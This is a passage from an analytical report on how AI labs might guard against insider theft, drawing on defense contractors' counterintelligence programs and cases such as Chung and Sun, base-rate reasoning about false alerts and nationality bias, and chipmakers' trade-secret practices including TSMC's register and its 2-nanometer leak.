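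Lockheed's leaders readily supported a counterintelligence office that focused on outside threats, but some asked whether watching employees fit the company's values. Thomas's team responded by putting checks on the office. Leaders from the legal, ethics, personnel and security divisions formed a steering committee that met every quarter, and the office agreed to annual audits. The team then spent nearly two years explaining the program to employees before starting it. A focus group disliked being told to "report" odd behavior, so the company asked people to "engage" instead.

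### Choosing technologies and briefing staff

The office first has to decide which technologies a foreign intelligence service would most want. In 2019 Lockheed's counterintelligence office and its engineering council held a symposium on two of them. About 100 people attended, including officials from the FBI, the CIA and DCSA. The officials described the threats, and Lockheed's engineers explained how the two technologies were likely to develop. The organizers concluded that the engineers needed to know more about the threats.

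A briefing is more useful when it lists only a few things to protect. Lockheed Martin's *Counterintelligence Capability Without Compromise*, a 2015 briefing for cleared staff, lists 14 kinds of information that spies look for, including marketing strategies and phone directories. An engineer at a conference can't avoid all 14 subjects, but could remember not to discuss two technologies.

The briefing also teaches staff to recognize elicitation. A skilled collector may flatter an expert or say something false, hoping the expert will correct it. At an AI conference, a stranger might remark that surely no lab still uses a certain training method, and a researcher who knows better might be tempted to correct the claim. Lockheed suggests replying "Why do you ask?" or pointing the person to public sources.

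Before a trip abroad, employees should borrow a device that holds no sensitive files. Their pre-travel briefing warns them not to trust hotel safes or plug foreign storage devices into their computers. They should tell security staff if anyone seems to have searched their room, if someone made them hand over a device, or if a stranger contacts them after they get home.

### A paid consulting offer, step by step

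Expert networks are companies that pay specialists to talk to clients, who often stay anonymous. They are legal, but a foreign intelligence service can use one as cover. *Expert Networks*, a 2025 slide presentation by Pyzynski, describes how Lockheed's counterintelligence staff handled such an approach.

On February 23, 2023, an expert network based abroad emailed a 31-year-old finance manager at the company, offering to pay him for a one-hour call about negotiating with aircraft suppliers. He had a secret clearance and a detailed public LinkedIn profile. He asked whether the work would be regular and quoted $100 an hour. The network's representative asked for his payment details and sent a list of questions. On the call, he learned that the client was in Asia, and the caller asked what it cost to source, build and deliver an F-16 fighter.

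Counterintelligence staff stepped in within 48 hours of the contact. The manager told them that the F-16 question had seemed strange but not suspicious, and that he would have continued unless someone told him to stop. They also learned that he had failed to report two foreign romantic relationships, trips to see those partners, and a court order garnishing his wages. He agreed to report any further approaches, and four more people contacted him by April 7. The FBI interviewed him, and he later resigned.

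Pyzynski's office confirmed that the manager had completed his annual security training, but he still said he hadn't known that he should report the offer. Training alone would not have brought the offer to light. Pyzynski doesn't explain what triggered the alert, but it evidently wasn't a report from the manager. The offer also shows that engineers aren't the only targets. At an AI lab, someone in finance might know how many chips the company has ordered and when its next large training run will start.

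### Reviewing a lead and passing it on

A consulting offer is weak evidence by itself, so Lockheed's investigators combined personnel, security and computer records with interviews. They sometimes began an investigation when they learned the company was about to fire someone, but more often they relied on tips from employees. Thomas asked supervisors to report what they had noticed without trying to work out the motive.

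Most leads turned out to be harmless. By 2015 the program had led to 13 firings, and Thomas said some of those people had downloaded information the company didn't want to get out. He also said that all 13 had left before doing any damage and that he knew of no harm from an insider, though this is his own assessment of a program he directed.

Lawyers should review a lead before the company acts on it. USALearning's *Insider Threat Awareness Briefing* (2024), a government training document, advises programs to consult lawyers regularly and requires them to protect employees' privacy and civil liberties. It also says that using legitimate whistleblowing channels does not make someone an insider threat. A lawyer might ask whether the company can legally read a set of messages, or whether it would have opened the same case against another employee.

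Under eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, a contractor must promptly write to the nearest FBI field office about actual, probable or even possible espionage at any of its sites, and send a copy to its supervising agency. For most defense contractors that agency is DCSA, which also receives reports of suspicious contacts and of damaging information about cleared employees. Contractors may not base a report about an employee on "rumor or innuendo," but courts have protected them from defamation claims over reports that the rules require. Once the FBI has a case, it can seek search warrants and follow people outside work, which a company's investigators can't do.

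### How foreign services approach contractors

DCSA receives about 30,000 reports of suspicious contacts a year and narrows them to 4,000 or 5,000 credible ones, according to *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* (Vergun, 2025). In fiscal 2021 it received nearly 24,000, HSToday reported. The increase could mean that foreign services are making more approaches, or that contractors have become better at reporting them. More than 80 percent of the reports aren't judged credible, so an office that wants to hear about the real approaches has to welcome many harmless reports.

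In the agency's latest breakdown of reported attempts to collect information, the most common method was sending a résumé to a contractor, at 28 percent (DCSA, 2026). Approaches to experts, such as paid consulting offers, made up 21 percent, and the misuse of business dealings with partners and suppliers made up 16 percent. Email was the most common channel, at 32 percent.

These figures include only attempts that somebody noticed and reported. An employee who secretly accepts an offer won't report it, so the breakdown probably understates the methods that work best. The breakdown is still useful to an AI lab, which receives thousands of résumés and whose researchers get consulting offers all the time. The lab's recruiters should be able to send a strange application to the counterintelligence office as easily as a researcher can forward a strange email.

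### Dongfan Chung and the documents under the house

Dongfan Chung, a Chinese-born engineer who became a US citizen in 1972, worked on the space shuttle for Rockwell and then for Boeing, which bought Rockwell's space business in 1996. *Former Boeing Engineer Sentenced to Nearly 16 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2010) says he acted as a Chinese agent for more than three decades. The earliest letters in the case date from 1979, and the FBI searched his house in 2006, so the documents cover about 27 years.

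According to *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011), the appeals court opinion that upheld Chung's convictions, a Chinese aviation official asked him in 1985 for information on aircraft and helicopters, and he offered material on the space shuttle as well. A 1987 letter from another official suggested cover stories for a trip to China and recommended passing information through Chi Mak, an engineer at a different contractor. Just before a trip to China in 2002, Chung downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications from a restricted Boeing database. He used correction fluid to hide the user name, date or other details on more than a third of them. He retired that September, returned as a contractor in 2003, downloaded more specifications that fall and flew to China again in December.

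The FBI found Chung while investigating Chi Mak. In October 2005 agents saw Chung's name in Mak's address books, and the following June they found the 1987 letter in Mak's home. They then searched Chung's trash, where he had hidden Boeing documents between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. In September 2006 they found about 300,000 pages of company documents in his home, most of them in a storage area under the house. He was 73 when a judge sentenced him to 188 months in prison.

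Boeing had guards at the door, security training and confidentiality agreements, and it reserved the right to search employees' bags and cars, but none of this exposed Chung. A counterintelligence office that compared large downloads with foreign travel would have had reason to question him in 2002, but that was 17 years after he offered the shuttle material. The manuals he sent in the 1980s would have left no download log. The lead that exposed him came from a search of another company's employee, which Boeing had no power to conduct.

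### Wei Sun and the laptop

Wei Sun had been an engineer at Raytheon, a missile maker, for almost ten years when he filed a foreign travel notice in December 2018. He wrote that he planned to take his company laptop. Security staff told him not to, because taking its files abroad would violate export law. ClearanceJobs' *Engineer Violates ITAR and Gets Arrested* (2020), which draws on court papers, reports that Sun left with the laptop around December 18. On January 7 he used it to connect to Raytheon's network from abroad and resigned by email.

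When Sun came back, he told security staff that he had visited only Singapore and the Philippines. His account of the itinerary was inconsistent, and he eventually admitted taking the laptop to China, according to Quartz's *Raytheon engineer arrested for taking US missile defense secrets to China*. A company lawyer examined the laptop and found technical files that Sun could not legally export. The FBI arrested him on January 23, about five weeks after he left.

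Sun pleaded guilty to one count of violating the Arms Export Control Act and received 38 months in prison. The files he took included data on an advanced missile guidance system. Quartz reported that court documents described some of the files as classified, but *Former Raytheon Engineer Sentenced for Exporting Sensitive Military-Related Technology to China*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, calls the material unclassified. His motive is unclear. ClearanceJobs found it odd that a spy would resign using the laptop he was forbidden to take abroad and then bring it back to the United States.

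Raytheon's travel procedure made the case much easier to investigate. A login from abroad would normally prove little, but the company had a record of telling Sun to leave that laptop at home. The procedure didn't protect the files, because they were already in China by the time anyone questioned him. The lead prosecutor told Quartz, speaking generally, that somebody could copy a computer left in a hotel room without its owner knowing. Collecting the laptop before the trip and lending Sun an empty one would have prevented the loss, whatever his motive. A travel notice also depends on the traveler's honesty, and a careful thief would not have mentioned the laptop.

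### Why most flagged employees are innocent

Investigators could use software to search for combinations such as Chung's downloads and travel. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two of the example lab's 2,000 staff are malicious, and the software flags 90 percent of malicious people and 1 percent of everyone else. On average it flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 malicious people and 0.01 × 1,998, or about 20, innocent ones. Only about 8 percent of the roughly 22 people flagged are malicious.

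There are 999 innocent people for each malicious one, so most alerts will be false even if the system is right about 99 percent of innocent people. The table shows how the results change if one assumption is different.

| Assumption | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 20 | 8% |
| The system catches every malicious person | 20 | 9% |
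| The system wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 1% | 2 | 47% |
| Malicious staff are as rare as firings under Lockheed's program | 20 | 1% |

Catching more of the guilty hardly helps, while cutting false alarms helps a great deal. The last row uses Lockheed's 13 firings among 112,000 employees, or about one in 8,600. Lockheed may have missed some malicious employees, but its rate suggests that two in 2,000 could be too high.

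A false-alarm rate also depends on the period it covers. If a system wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent staff each month, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 11 percent of them at least once in a year, or about 227 people at the example lab. A supplier that advertises a 1 percent false-alarm rate should have to say whether that is per day, month or year.

Investigators should start by assuming that an alert probably has an innocent explanation. A large download may belong to an approved project, and a 3 a.m. login may come from someone whose experiment crashed. As with the alerts at Société Générale, they should confirm the explanation with a source the employee doesn't control. They can often do this without telling the employee's manager, who might remember the suspicion long after the office has dropped it.

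Suppose this first review clears 90 percent of the innocent people and mistakenly clears 10 percent of the guilty. About two innocent and 1.6 guilty people remain, so even after two stages a suspect is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Those odds may justify an interview or a closer look at file transfers, but not firing anyone. If the person can export model weights, the lab could pause that permission for a few days, since a short pause, unlike a theft, can be reversed. It should do so without telling the team why.

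The investigators also need time. If each case took 20 hours, a figure invented for illustration, 22 alerts would take 440 hours, or 11 weeks of one person's work. An overloaded office may close cases without checking them, or treat the alert itself as evidence. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), a paper from an intelligence and national security trade group, warns that acting on false alarms without enough human review can create legal and reputational risks. It recommends using AI to support investigators' decisions rather than to make them.

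An employee who triggers no alert may still be malicious. If a system has a 90 percent detection rate and two employees are malicious, it has a 19 percent chance of missing at least one of them.

### Suspicion based on nationality

Chung and Sun were both born in China, and DCSA traced 43 percent of reported incidents to East Asia and the Pacific. That figure measures where the approaches came from, not how likely any group of employees is to accept them, so it is not a reason for a lab to watch its Chinese-born staff more closely.

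Nationality is also a very poor way to find a thief. Suppose 400 of the example lab's staff were born in a country whose intelligence service worries the lab. Even if both malicious employees were among them, only 0.5 percent of the people flagged would be malicious, compared with 8 percent of those flagged by the warning system. If a foreign service had recruited someone born elsewhere, the filter would miss that person. Lockheed's 2015 briefing includes the case of Ana Montes, a senior US intelligence official who spied for Cuba but wasn't born there.

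Searching one group more than another can make a false belief about that group look true. If 5 percent of employees in each of two groups have broken a minor security rule, and investigators check 200 people from one group and 20 from the other, they should expect to find ten violations in the first and one in the second. Someone who sees only the totals may decide that the first group needs even more attention. A warning system trained on those cases could repeat the same mistake, and INSA warns that AI models can reinforce existing biases.

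A system that doesn't record birthplace can still single out employees born abroad. Lockheed's briefing lists odd working hours as a possible sign of insider activity, and an employee with parents in Shanghai or Bangalore may well be online late at night. The office should check how often each alert rule flags people from different backgrounds and whether those alerts lead to confirmed violations.

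Suspicion can also affect how investigators interpret technical evidence. In 2015 federal prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese-born physicist at Temple University, with sharing the design of a restricted laboratory device with scientists in China. They dropped the charges four months later, after experts explained that the emails described different technology. Xi later sued, alleging among other things that investigators had targeted him because of his ethnicity. Before a lab contacts the FBI, it can reduce the risk of such a mistake by asking an independent researcher to read the technical evidence with the employee's name removed.

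Federal law protects both applicants and current staff from discrimination based on national origin. The contractor reporting rules also require companies to report attempts by anyone, "regardless of nationality," to get classified information from cleared staff. A lab can follow the same principle by investigating conduct, such as hiding a trip or copying files without a work reason, and by applying the same rules to everyone with the same access. This also encourages staff to report approaches by foreign services. A researcher with relatives abroad may be the most likely target, but will be reluctant to report an approach if researchers who do so are usually investigated.

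### What AI labs have and what they lack

AI labs have begun to hire people with experience of this work. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. It has also hired from the CIA, according to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times report. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA.

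Former intelligence officers know how foreign intelligence services recruit people and how to interview someone without making an accusation. But they can't bring their old agency's files, and former colleagues can't lawfully pass them classified warnings unless they have both the clearance and an official need for the information. If the FBI learned from a secret source that a foreign service was targeting a lab's researcher, it might be able to give the lab only a vague warning.

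Federal duties to report foreign contacts cover only a lab's cleared staff, if it has any. The lab can write similar duties into its employment contracts, for example by requiring people with access to weights to report foreign job offers and paid consulting. It would have to decide for itself whether to enforce them, since it couldn't cite a government customer's rules to a senior researcher who ignored them. Any reports the lab itself made would be voluntary, as with a termination registry, so it couldn't count on the protection from defamation claims that contractors get.

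Some counterintelligence work needs no government access. One example is a technical sweep, in which specialists search a room for hidden microphones and cameras. The recorder behind OpenAI's conference-room television shows why a lab needs these sweeps. Specialists also have to look behind furniture, because a device that stores sound without transmitting it gives off no radio signal to detect. Even if sweeps always found the device, a recorder planted on a random day would run for an average of three and a half days with weekly sweeps and about two weeks with monthly ones. A lab could do daily sweeps of the rooms where it discusses its most valuable research and sweep the rest less often.

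Labs can also ask their local FBI office for unclassified briefings and use DCSA's free security advice. They could warn one another about suspicious recruiters by sharing the names of fake profiles and expert networks. This would avoid most of the legal trouble of a termination registry, because the labs wouldn't be exchanging employees' names. If one recruiter wrote to two researchers at each of five labs, no single lab would see much of a pattern, but together they would know of ten approaches.

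## Protecting manufacturing secrets as chipmakers do

A counterintelligence office looks for outsiders who want a company's secrets, but it doesn't decide which documents an engineer may open or whether phones are allowed in a room. Chipmakers have worked on those rules for decades, and their secrets are closer to an AI lab's algorithmic insights than anything in a bank or a missile factory.

Making a modern chip takes hundreds of steps, sometimes more than a thousand. Each step has settings, such as a temperature or a gas mixture, that engineers found by trial and error. Thousands of people need some of these settings to do their jobs, and few of them hold a security clearance. They can resign and join a competitor, which may pay well for what they remember, including which settings failed. Nearly all of this is also true of researchers who know how to train a large model.

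Chipmakers have one advantage over AI labs, where a single research idea can be valuable by itself. Industry sources cited by TrendForce, a market research firm, thought no single setting would let a rival reproduce a production line. They did think data on improving yield, the share of chips that work, could greatly speed up a rival's mass production.

### TSMC's rules for proprietary information

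Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips for companies such as Nvidia and Apple. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, a committee reviews the company's policies on proprietary information every quarter. The chief information security officer chairs the committee, and its members include the vice presidents for legal affairs, human resources, research and operations. An AI lab could copy that membership at almost no cost, and a head of research who had helped write a rule would find it harder to waive it just before a launch.

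Around 2018, TSMC described giving new employees a course on its confidentiality rules on their first day and a refresher every year. Suppliers had to sign a confidentiality letter and complete training before they entered. TSMC also made short films about the rules, and 93 percent of employees agreed that the campaign had deepened their awareness. This is weak evidence that the campaign worked, because it measures what employees thought of the campaign rather than what they did afterward.

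TSMC says little in public about how it controls access to documents. Chang Chung-hsin (2026), a legal scholar who used to work at Taiwan's intellectual property office, pieced together an account from press reports in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*. He writes that only people with a suitable rank and a need to know can open key technical files. The system logs who opened a file, when, from where, on what device, for how long and what they did with it. It flags odd patterns, such as a login from outside by someone who is in the building, a burst of downloads, or a reader who turns pages at perfectly regular intervals.

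### Phones, paper and divided recipes

Chipmakers also restrict what people carry. Samsung has employees and visitors disable their phone cameras at its chip sites, and its printers use special paper that sets off detectors at the exits. In 2023, after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, the company banned such AI tools on its devices.

Banning one way of taking files can push a thief toward another. An employee who left the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix for Huawei in 2022 had worked at a Shanghai office that banned USB drives, so the employee printed thousands of pages shortly before leaving. The office's printing records helped prove the theft afterward but didn't prevent it. Managers can also undo a ban. A trial court in Taiwan found that a manager at the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC had unlocked the USB port on an engineer's laptop. The engineer could then open files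 he had taken from his former employer, Micron.

A more basic protection is to divide the recipe among teams. One team handles etching, which removes material to form the circuits, while another handles lithography, which prints the pattern. An engineer who knows only one step can't give away the rest. But engineers who work on yield have to trace defects back through many steps, so they see more of the recipe than most. At an AI lab, the people who work out why a training run failed are in a similar position.

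### The trade-secret register

In 2013 TSMC began building an internal register of its trade secrets. An engineer who finds a better way to do something files a detailed account of it, which TSMC calls a "formatted record". TSMC's public accounts don't list the fields on the form, though the company gives templates to suppliers that want their own registers. To be useful in court, an entry would need at least a date, the contributors' names and a description specific enough to separate the invention from common knowledge. It should also record where the supporting files are and who may read them.

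The main incentive is recognition. Each year TSMC gives Golden Trade Secret Awards to the entries that do most for its competitive position. The company's *A Record High of Over 8,800 Trade Secrets Registered* describes senior managers presenting the awards at the factories. According to TSMC, an AI model now ranks the entries and suggests candidates to an evaluation committee. Recognition matters for AI labs because a researcher who keeps a method secret usually gives up the credit that a published paper would bring.

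By May 2026 the register had 670,000 entries, of which 3,858, or about one in 174, had won awards. The published accounts describe the committee's review as a way to choose winners and don't mention anyone checking whether each of the other entries is really a secret.

The register's growth gives some reason for doubt. Engineers filed about 8,800 entries in 2018, which met the company's target for the year and set a record. The total rose from about 100,000 in January 2021 to more than 610,000 by July 2025, or over 9,000 a month. TSMC itself grew much more slowly during those years. Perhaps engineers started recording much smaller improvements, or the company changed what it counted. A lab that sets targets for the number of entries should expect many trivial ones.

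The register also works with TSMC's personnel and computer systems to track joint projects with outside partners and identify talented staff, according to Lee in *TSMC to market system to manage trade secrets, its lawyer says*. In 2024 TSMC combined it with software that reminds staff to file and software that monitors for misappropriation. TrendForce (2025), citing the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, reported that the company also uses the register to keep outsiders' technology from contaminating its own. If a rival later accused TSMC of theft, a dated entry could help show that its engineers already had the idea.

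### Dated records and "reasonable steps" in court

A company that sues over stolen know-how must prove that it was a trade secret, which generally means showing that the information wasn't widely known, that its secrecy had value, and that the company took reasonable steps to protect it. If the company claims tens of thousands of files, Chang writes, it can exhaust itself proving that each one qualifies. A register made before the dispute narrows the job to specific entries with dates and authors. Jeanne Wang, a Taipei lawyer whom Lee interviewed, said that a company without such a register would need considerable effort just to find its evidence.

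The same problem arises in the United States, where California state courts require a company to identify its secret "with reasonable particularity" before it can demand related evidence from the defendant. A lab that could only claim that a former researcher "knew how our training works" would have trouble meeting this requirement.

A register entry doesn't prove that the company protected the information. US law requires protective measures to be reasonable, but not perfect. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a maker of printing presses kept its part drawings in a vault but lent copies to suppliers, who often failed to return them. A federal appeals court let the case go to trial because tighter security would have had costs, including lost productivity.

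Taiwanese courts have applied a similar requirement to many kinds of company. Taiwan's intellectual property office (TIPO) publishes a digest of their rulings. One company hadn't been able to mark every document confidential, but the court accepted a warning at the bottom of the emails that carried them. Another had physical controls and limits on email, and won on this point even though it had no rule about USB drives. A third lost because most of its employees held several jobs at once and could all open the disputed files.

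That third company sounds like a young AI lab. If anyone with access to the code can read the details of unrelated projects, as some OpenAI employees complained, a defendant could argue that the lab never treated those details as secret. A defendant could make that argument in an American court too, although the Taiwanese rulings wouldn't bind the judge. Restricting access therefore protects a lab's legal rights as well as its files. In a separate prosecution, an April 2026 order from 智慧財產及商業法院, *115年度刑營秘聲字第7號*, records TSMC's statement that it strictly controls remote connections to its servers and has employees sign confidentiality agreements.

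### The 2-nanometer leak

TSMC's controls faced a serious test when a former engineer, Chen Li-ming, went to work for one of its suppliers, the Japanese chipmaking-equipment company Tokyo Electron. Chen had been in a yield engineering unit at TSMC and joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan subsidiary. Prosecutors said Chen asked former colleagues for technical details of TSMC's 2-nanometer process, then its next generation, to help Tokyo Electron sell more etching equipment for it (Taipei Times, 2026).

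In August 2023 Wu Ping-chun, a TSMC engineer, opened a secret file on a work laptop in a meeting room at the company's headquarters, and Chen photographed the screen with a phone. In May 2025 another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, opened a file at home by remote access, and Chen photographed that too. Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft* reports these details from the court's summary.

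Wu and Ko had permission to see what they opened, so the access rules didn't stop them. A limit on downloads wouldn't have either, because the information left TSMC as photographs rather than files. According to the press reports that Chang summarizes, they were detected because the system flagged the regular rhythm of the page-turning, and security camera footage from a Starbucks showed Chen photographing a laptop page by page. The reports also describe Chen, while still at TSMC, logging in from home for about three minutes at a time to stay under an alarm's threshold. These reports appeared before the trial, and Domino Theory's account of the court's summary doesn't mention a Starbucks, so the details are less certain than the fact that photographs were taken.

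TSMC reported the case to prosecutors on July 8, 2025. The Standard's *TSMC cracks down on potential trade secret breach* quotes a statement in which the company credited its "comprehensive and robust monitoring mechanisms" with identifying the problem early. That seems generous, since Chen had photographed Wu's screen almost two years before.

The monitoring also appears to have missed a second leak. From May 2024, Chen Wei-chieh, another TSMC employee, used an unsuspecting colleague's password to open files and sent pictures of them to Chen Li-ming. The access log would have shown the colleague's name. The files concerned a 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometer) process, a generation beyond 2 nanometers, which some news reports wrongly call a 14-nanometer process. Prosecutors found this leak after discovering TSMC's secrets in the cloud storage of Tokyo Electron's subsidiary. Requiring a physical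 security key at login, as Anthropic does for model weights, would make it harder to log in with a colleague's password.

On April 27, 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. The judge said Chen Li-ming was believed to have used relationships with former colleagues to get the secrets, WOKV reported. The Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on July 30, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Wu and Ko hadn't appealed. A Tokyo Electron employee who had destroyed evidence received a suspended sentence and was still appealing.

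The court also fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (about $5 million), but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. The subsidiary told Reuters that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). After the first indictments, Tokyo Electron had said it found no evidence that the 2-nanometer technology had reached third parties.

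### Samsung's memory chips and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016, makes DRAM, the main working memory in computers and phones. South Korean prosecutors said CXMT recruited a former Samsung department head surnamed Kim, who gave it Samsung's process for making an 18-nanometer generation of DRAM. They indicted Kim in January 2024, and a Seoul trial court imposed a seven-year prison sentence in February 2025.

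In December 2025 the prosecutors charged ten people over a more advanced generation of the technology, which they said had cost Samsung 1.6 trillion won, or more than $1 billion, to develop. They alleged that one researcher had copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook by hand before leaving Samsung for CXMT.

Disabling cameras and blocking USB ports does not stop someone from copying by hand into a notebook. Dividing the recipe should have limited what one person could copy, but according to the prosecutors this researcher could read hundreds of steps in sequence. Samsung's controls did not prevent the loss, and the prosecutors brought charges over the notebook about nine years after CXMT began recruiting. By then CXMT was already mass-producing its own advanced DRAM.

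### Three thefts from ASML

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto chips. In the best-known theft from the company, former employees of its Silicon Valley subsidiary took source code to XTAL, a startup founded in 2014 that made competing products. A California jury found against XTAL in 2018, and a court awarded ASML $845 million the next year. XTAL had already filed for bankruptcy, so ASML could expect to collect little of the money.

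In February 2023, ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. It said it had begun an internal review when it learned of the theft, that the theft might have broken export rules, and that it didn't consider the loss material to its business. It gave few details about how it found out, so outsiders can't tell whether a download alert detected the theft or someone reported the employee.

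In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced German Aksenov, a Russian engineer who had worked at the Dutch chip companies ASML and NXP, to three years in prison for breaking sanctions by passing technical information to someone in Russia. The court found that he had sent files through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but acquitted him of taking money for them. The companies' controls hadn't kept the files from leaving. The Dutch government had also banned Aksenov from the country for 20 years on national security grounds, which suggests that state investigators played a larger part in the case than any warning from ASML.

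The XTAL case may be the most useful of these for an AI lab because it involved source code. A chip recipe has to suit particular machines, but a competitor can use stolen source code on ordinary computers almost at once. Much of an AI lab's training know-how is also in source code.

### What national-technology laws add

An engineer who breaks company rules can lose a job, but in Taiwan and South Korea, stealing technology that the government has listed as nationally important can also bring a long prison term. Taiwan passed its law in 2022 and published its first list, which includes advanced chip manufacturing, in December 2023. Bruyas (2026) reports in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* that the TSMC verdicts were the first convictions under the law. Liu reports in *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* that prosecutors have also indicted a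 former TSMC deputy manager over listed technology.

The table simplifies what prosecutors must show about a thief's purpose under each law.

| Offense | Purpose that prosecutors must show | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: ordinary trade secret | Unlawful gain or harm to the owner | Up to 5 years |
| Taiwan: ordinary trade secret, for use abroad | The same, plus intent to use it outside Taiwan | 1 to 10 years |
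| Taiwan: listed technology, for use abroad | Intent to use it outside Taiwan | 3 to 10 years |
| Taiwan: listed technology, for a foreign power | Acting for a foreign state or a body it controls | 5 to 12 years |
| South Korea: listed technology, sent abroad | Knowledge that someone will use it abroad | At least 3 years |
| United States: theft of a trade secret | Benefit to someone other than the owner, and harm to the owner | Up to 10 years |
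| United States: economic espionage | Intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government | Up to 15 years |

The third row made a large difference in the TSMC case. Chen Li-ming worked for a company in Taiwan, but its Japanese parent was enough to bring in the heavier penalties. Prosecutors didn't have to show that the Japanese government was involved. In the United States, Linwei Ding's espionage convictions failed because the evidence didn't prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Under a law like Taiwan's, prosecutors would have had to prove only that he intended to use Google's technology in China.

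Under Taiwan's law, the company that receives the secrets can also be fined for an employee's theft unless it did its utmost to prevent the crime. Prosecutors charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary because, Chang writes, it had general rules and warnings but no evidence of specific preventive measures. An AI lab that hires from its rivals could apply the same standard to itself, for example by searching new employees' uploads for another company's files.

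These laws also limit the victim's say in whether a case is prosecuted. In Taiwan, prosecutors need a complaint from the owner to pursue an ordinary theft, but they can act without one if the theft was for use abroad or involved listed technology. A fourth TSMC employee whom Chen had approached escaped charges because the conduct counted as ordinary theft and TSMC didn't complain. Chang thinks TSMC was probably rewarding the employee for cooperating. Companies have asked for the same discretion in the more serious cases so that they could spare minor participants who expose the organizers, but the government has refused.

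South Korea's law regulates more of a company's daily work. Companies that hold listed technology must restrict access to it and must get the government's approval, or at least notify the government, before exporting it. An amendment that took effect in July 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking it abroad to 6.5 billion won, or more than $4 million, and made the offense easier to prove.

The United States has no equivalent list that turns a company's trade secrets into protected national technology. Its export controls restrict some transfers abroad, as Wei Sun's case showed. Otherwise, a lab depends mainly on general trade-secret law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a lab can sue in federal court, seek an order barring use of the secret, and recover damages, which the court can triple if the theft was willful and malicious. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order the seizure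 of stolen material before the defendant knows about the suit. But the law doesn't protect a lab from a rival that discovers the same method independently, as AI researchers often do.

### A register for an AI lab

A lab could start a register within weeks, since it needs no new law or special building. Fortune Shieh, TSMC's associate general counsel, advises companies to start with the essentials in one part of the business. A lab might begin with the team that develops its training methods. The entries should include failed experiments, because a rival that knows which methods to skip can save months of computing time.

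The work would be manageable. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each of the example lab's 500 researchers spends 15 minutes a month writing one entry, and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. The 6,000 entries a year would take 1,500 hours to write and 500 to review, or about one full-time job in all. An AI model could save time by drafting entries from experiment records. The reviewer should be a senior researcher with a lawyer available, since a lawyer alone may not know whether a method is already public.

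The greatest danger is the register itself, because a file that explains a lab's best ideas in clear language and ranks them by value would save a thief years of searching. When Lee asked whether TSMC's database might attract hackers, Shieh said the company encrypts it automatically. Encryption protects against someone who steals the files, but not against an employee with permission to read them.

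A lab can reduce this danger by leaving the ideas out of the central register. Each entry would hold a code name, a date, the contributors, the location of the full description and a cryptographic hash of it. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the string, so the lab could later show a court that the description hadn't changed since the date of the entry. The descriptions would stay with each project, under whatever compartments the lab uses. Someone who stole only the register would learn who works on what, which is still useful to a recruiter, but not how the methods work.

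A register would not have stopped Chen's camera or the notebook at Samsung. It helps mostly after a theft, when the lab needs to prove what it lost, though the security team can also use it to decide which files to watch most closely.

Logging document views is the other control that a lab could adopt quickly, but it would need to log each software agent's reading under the name of the employee who directs it, and record what that employee asked for. TSMC's reported alert flags reading at a steady pace, because people normally read irregularly. Agents at an AI lab open documents at a steady pace all day, so the same rule would flag them constantly. A thief might also ask an agent for a summary and never open the document.

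### What depends on having a factory

Phone bans work best where people have to be on site. A chip engineer who handles wafers passes through a gate and changes into cleanroom clothing, so security staff can inspect everyone at the same point, but an AI researcher can manage a training run from home. TSMC had this weakness too, since Ko opened the secret file remotely from home. A lab could require people to read its few most valuable documents in a room without phones, but it would lose a good deal of work if it applied that rule to everyday code.

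Chipmakers also have more time to win a case before the secret loses its value. Chen photographed 2-nanometer files in August 2023, and TSMC did not begin volume production until the last quarter of 2025. The secrets were still worth protecting when the Supreme Court ruled in July 2026, almost 13 months after TSMC went to prosecutors. Few training methods stay both secret and valuable for three years. An AI lab that wins its case may find that the stolen method is already out of date, or that every competitor has it.

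Equipment slows down a chip thief even more. If the prosecutors' account is right, CXMT had former Samsung engineers and their notes but still took about seven years from its founding to mass-produce advanced DRAM. It had to adapt the manufacturing steps to its own machines and get them to work reliably. A rival AI lab already has the chips it needs and could test a stolen training idea within days. Small companies still lack the computing power for large-scale methods, so AI labs keep some of this protection, but it is weakest against the competitors that would gain most from a theft.

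AI secrets are short-lived, so each entry in a lab's register could also have a review date, perhaps six months away, when someone checks whether the method has appeared in a paper or a rival's product. If it has, the lab can close the entry and lift the restrictions on discussing it. Researchers would then have fewer rules to follow, and the security team fewer files to watch.

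## Limiting who knows what inside an AI lab

Chipmakers can divide a recipe by manufacturing step. AI research has fewer natural divisions, so a lab has to decide how to split its knowledge into compartments, each open only to people named on a list.

### Choosing and grouping the ideas

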